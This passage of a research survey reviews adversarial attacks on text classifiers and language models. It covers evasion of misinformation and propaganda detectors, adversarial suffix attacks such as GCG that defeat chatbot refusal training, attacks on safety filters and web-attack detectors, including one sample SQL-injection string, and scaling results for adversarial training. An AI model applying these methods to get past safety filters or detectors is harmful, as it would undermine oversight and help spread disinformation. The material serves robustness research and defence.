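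Synonym replacement, the closest of the nine instructions to the attacks in earlier sections, was the weakest. Used alone, it fooled GPT-3.5 only 3.2% of the time, or 6.8% with examples. But it made only one attempt per text and, unlike TextFooler, had no scores to guide it. Without examples, no single instruction averaged more than 15%, so much of PromptAttack's success comes from trying all nine. At the default settings, GPT-3.5's answers can also vary between calls, so a few of those tries may have succeeded by chance.

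The filter is a weak check on meaning, since BERTScore can stay high when one word in a sentence changes to its opposite. The wording of the request adds to the risk of a changed meaning, because a model can make a text that "should be classified as" negative by writing a negative text. This might explain an odd result on film-review sentences, where adding examples to the instruction to restructure the sentence raised its success rate against GPT-3.5 from 17.6% to 48.9%. On the other five test sets, examples made little difference to that instruction's success rate.

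### Misinformation classifiers and a limit of 50 queries

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) examines attacks on classifiers that judge the credibility of text, which attackers have an obvious motive to fool. Its benchmark, BODEGA, covers four tasks: recognising propaganda in single sentences, checking claims against evidence, detecting rumours in Twitter threads, and identifying news articles from strongly partisan sources. Each task has about 400 texts to attack.

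In one case, a recurrent network labelled a sentence as propaganda with 95% certainty. The sentence began "Despite the hysteria of the left" and described the Trump administration as having been firm with Russia. BERT-Attack tried 26 versions before changing "Despite" to "Given", which made the network reverse its decision with 55% certainty. Przybyła and colleagues count this as a good adversarial example. The new word alters the logic of the sentence, but the loaded phrase "hysteria of the left" is still there, so the propaganda label still fits.

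BODEGA scores each attempt by multiplying three numbers: 1 if the label changed or 0 if it didn't, a score from 0 to 1 for how similar the altered text is to the original in meaning, and another from 0 to 1 for how similar it is in spelling. An altered text that changes the label and has a meaning score of 0.8 and a spelling score of 0.9 gets 0.72. The meaning score comes from BLEURT, an automatic measure originally used to evaluate machine translation.

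Two of the benchmark's developers later helped build TREPAT, the rephrasing attack from *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*. TREPAT splits the text into sentences or shorter phrases and asks a language model to rewrite each one. If the model rewrites "the recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "the recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease", TREPAT extracts three changes, the first being "rise of" to "surge in". It then tries combinations of changes on the classifier, keeping the five most promising versions at each step.

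Six language models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters gave similar results, and none was best on every task. The most effective requests were for a change of style, making news and encyclopaedia text less formal and Twitter posts more formal.

The main tests allowed only 50 queries per text, because the researchers estimated that social media sites let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day. The table shows how often three methods changed a BERT classifier's label, with the average meaning score of the successful texts in brackets. The last column is for a simpler version of TREPAT that submits the rewrites whole.

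| Task and average length | BERT-Attack | TREPAT | Whole rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, 24 words | 34.6% (0.72) | 38.7% (0.71) | 56.3% (0.54) |
| Fact-checking, 41 words | 30.9% (0.76) | 44.4% (0.82) | 64.4% (0.73) |
| Rumours, 320 words | 5.3% (0.53) | 14.2% (0.87) | 17.1% (0.69) |
| Partisan news, 709 words | 0.0% (–) | 18.5% (0.94) | 30.0% (0.90) |

BERT-Attack uses one query per word to rank the words, so on the news articles it ran out of queries before replacing any and never succeeded. When it chose words in random order instead, it succeeded on 11% of the articles. The rewriting methods do not need a ranking, which gave them a large advantage on long texts. That advantage disappeared with 250 queries per text, and BeamAttack, an older method that mostly replaces words individually, did better.

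Submitting whole rewrites fooled the classifier most often but changed the meaning more. News articles had high scores for preserved meaning partly because they are long, and a few new phrases leave most of a 709-word article unchanged.

The two annotators who preferred TREPAT's texts for meaning preferred them less consistently for style. On three tasks, they found TREPAT's version more natural than the older attack's in 52% to 59% of the cases where they chose one, but on fact-checking they preferred it only 40% of the time. Some of its texts repeated themselves, as in "sincerely-held belief beliefs". The language models also tended to replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms, which is a drawback when the text to be disguised is propaganda.

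TREPAT still needs the classifier's scores, which someone posting on a real platform would not usually see.

### Older attacks on larger models

In the BODEGA experiments, attacks on Gemma, a Google language model tested with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT, so greater size did not reliably protect a model. In the later TREPAT experiments, too, the Gemma classifiers were not necessarily more robust than BERT.

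The Adversarial GLUE results above suggest the same. GPT-3.5 misclassified about a quarter of the texts chosen to fool BERT-style models, counting only those whose originals it had classified correctly. It was more robust than either version of Llama 2, but the larger Llama 2 did slightly worse than the smaller one. The models also differ in their training, so the comparison gives little evidence about the effect of size alone.

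*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) seems to contradict this. It reports that TextFooler fooled BERT on 93.75% of the texts BERT had classified correctly but never fooled Flan-T5 (250 million parameters), and that BERT-Attack never fooled RoBERTa. But these zero success rates are weak evidence. BERT's clean accuracy was 48% on a two-label task, slightly worse than guessing, and the other models scored 35% or lower, which suggests a fault in the set-up. The test on RoBERTa also covered only seven texts. An attack that worked 35% of the time would still fail on all seven about once in 20 tries (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05).

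### Where BERT-style classifiers still work

BERT-style models are small and fast, so developers still use them in systems that process a lot of text, including the search tools discussed earlier. Chatbot developers also use separate classifiers as safety filters, which screen what users ask and what the chatbot answers.

*WADBERT* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses two encoders of BERT's original size to detect attacks on websites in the requests that browsers send to a web server. A malicious request might give the password as "141c1u01' or 'a='a" to try to make the database treat the end of it as a condition that is always true. WADBERT classified 99.7% of requests correctly on one public dataset, CSIC2010, and 99.4% on another, SR-BH2020.

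The order of the fields in a request usually does not affect what the request does, but it can affect a model that reads the request as one long text. When Luo and colleagues reversed the fields, the F1 scores of six rival detectors fell by 4 to 11 percentage points on CSIC2010, while WADBERT's did not change. WADBERT encodes each field separately, combines them without information about position, and takes an average, so reordering cannot affect the result. This is a certified defence against reordering the fields, but not against changes to their contents.

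The researchers also ran five attacks that change the contents. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

| Attack | CSIC2010 | SR-BH2020 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 83.9% | 80.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 83.1% | 73.0% |
| BAE | 79.0% | 76.6% |
| CLARE | 75.3% | 68.2% |
| A2T, with substitutes from a masked language model | 64.7% | 63.2% |

A2T, the only white-box attack of the five, lowered WADBERT's accuracy the most. Under the other four, WADBERT kept far higher accuracy than BERT had on reviews in 2019 and 2020. One possible reason is that codes, symbols and field names have few synonyms, so an attack such as TextFooler has few substitutes to try.

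The altered requests are dangerous only if they still work as attacks. Changing the "or" in the password above would make the request harmless, even if it got past the detector. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity scores do not guarantee that an altered request is still valid or still carries out its attack. CLARE, for example, changed 37% of the words in the CSIC2010 requests. The results also do not separate malicious requests that got through from ordinary requests that WADBERT wrongly blocked, although the two errors would affect a website differently.

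Detectors of machine-written text have an advantage for researchers. Replacing a few words does not change who wrote the rest, so disputes about meaning have less effect on the correct label. In *Modeling the Attack*, Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) built such a detector from ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT with 149 million parameters. They used news texts written by people and by 13 language models. When set to mislabel at most 1% of the human-written texts, the detector identified 94.3% of the machine-written ones.

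They then trained ModernBERT on altered texts and tested it on several kinds of alteration. They also built a second version that first converts a text to a standard form by undoing common tricks. It then gives the classifier the text along with measures of how much the conversion changed it, such as edit distance and similarity of meaning. The table shows the share of altered machine-written texts that each version caught, again with 1% false alarms.

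| Alteration | Trained on altered texts | With measurements added |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | 69.6% | 91.5% |
| Paraphrasing | 51.2% | 85.4% |
| Mixture of sentence-level changes | 48.8% | 82.6% |

The measurements seem to help a great deal, but there are reasons for caution. Teja and colleagues altered only machine-written texts when they prepared the adversarial training data. If the second version learned from similar data, it could have treated any sign of tampering as proof that a machine wrote the text, and it might then mistake a person's writing for a machine's because of typing errors. The test set also had only about 109 original human texts, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means roughly one text. The researchers did not test attacks that query the detector and learn to keep the measurements small, leaving these for future work.

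### Does a larger model resist attacks better?

To isolate the effect of size, researchers need models that share a design and training data. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used ten sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text. As classifiers, these had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. They also used Qwen2.5, a stronger and more recent family, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

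The researchers fine-tuned the models on up to six tasks. Four were detecting spam, classifying IMDB reviews, choosing the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, and choosing the more harmless of two. The other two, used only with Pythia, were simple puzzles, such as deciding which of two words is longer. The researchers also tested whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 would refuse harmful requests.

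All three attacks leave the original text alone and add tokens to it, normally at the end:

- RandomToken adds ten random tokens and keeps trying new sets until one works or the budget runs out.
- GCG also adds ten tokens, but improves them in rounds. Like HotFlip, it uses a gradient to shortlist promising swaps, then tests some of them on the model and keeps the best.
- BEAST adds 25 tokens one at a time, choosing from the suggestions of a small language model and keeping the seven best versions at each step.

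The added text is mostly nonsense. One spam e-mail ended with "Final classifier ampa finish McDonaldterms lenslier nel". But the original text is intact, so the correct answer usually stays the same, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

Larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On IMDB, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, which is close to the size of BERT. On the word-length puzzle, size made no clear difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat harder to fool on IMDB and on judging harmlessness, but not on spam.

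The exception was refusing harmful requests, where larger models resisted attacks better at every step. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had already received safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently.

The effect of the attacker's budget was much more regular. If p is the success rate and C is the computing used, the results roughly follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

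log(p / (1 − p)) = a log C + b

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, and a and b depend on the model, task and attack. If a is 0.5, four times as much computing doubles the odds, because 4^0.5 = 2. A success rate of 1% would rise to about 2%, and one of 50% to about 67%. A low success rate at one computing budget therefore does not guarantee a low rate at a larger one.

### Training against a stronger and stronger attack

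Howe and colleagues then trained Pythia models of all sizes and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters to resist GCG. In each round, they attacked 200 training texts and added the results to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 texts, taking up to 800 from the pool and favouring recent examples and those that still caused large errors. They also strengthened the attack during training, from 8 steps of improvement per text to 64.

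On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds of training, and more rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds than small ones to become equally robust, but each round took so much more computing that they used more overall.

Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. But when GCG inserted its tokens 90% of the way through a spam e-mail instead of at the end, large Pythia models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect models of any size. The reading-comprehension model that Jia and Liang retrained in 2017 had failed similarly when the distracting sentence moved to the start of the passage.

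### If both sides double their computing

The researchers next asked how much computing an attacker needs to fool a trained model 2% of the time. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this cost rises roughly in a straight line as the defender spends more on adversarial training. In other words,

attack cost = c × (training cost)^s

where s is the slope of the line and c sets its height. With a slope of 1, doubling the training would double the cost of an attack, so neither side would gain if both doubled their spending. For every model in the main comparison, the slope was below 1.

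If the slope were 0.7 (an invented value) and the defender doubled the training compute, the attacker would need 2^0.7 ≈ 1.62 times as much compute to keep the success rate at 2%. An attacker who also doubled their compute would have about 23% more than necessary, so the success rate would rise above 2%. The gap widens with larger budgets. With a hundred times as much training compute, the attacker would need only 25 times as much. To double the compute an attacker needs, the defender would have to use about 2.7 times as much for training.

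The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. Larger models had a higher c in the formula, which shifted the line in the defender's favour, although the slope of each line was still below 1. A defender may therefore do better by moving to a larger model as well as training more. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if the trend continues beyond the sizes they tested, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it.

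The two computing figures also measure different things. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker needs more computing for each text. The defender's figure covers only adversarial training and leaves out the computing needed to pretrain a larger model and run it for every user. Attacks on large models take more computing partly because each call to the model does. An attacker who queries someone else's service does not pay for that computing directly.

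A training method that needs less compute could also change the slope. The researchers note that GCG produces training examples slowly, and that methods which perturb a model's internal vectors, as PGD does with word vectors, might favour the defender.

### From added tokens to replaced words

These results apply only indirectly to word substitution in BERT. Pythia and Qwen2.5 process text from left to right, whereas BERT processes it in both directions. GCG can also add any tokens, while a substitution attack must choose words that don't change the correct answer. Once it has tried all the acceptable synonyms, more computing will not help. In the 2021 benchmark of defences, for instance, accuracy under attack almost stopped falling at about 50 candidates per word. The computing needed for a substitution attack might therefore not follow a straight line.

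Size may also matter more for substitutions than for added tokens. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), cited by Howe and colleagues, found that larger models resisted a substitution attack somewhat better. In the BODEGA results, however, Gemma was more vulnerable than the smaller BERT, although the two models differ in much more than size.
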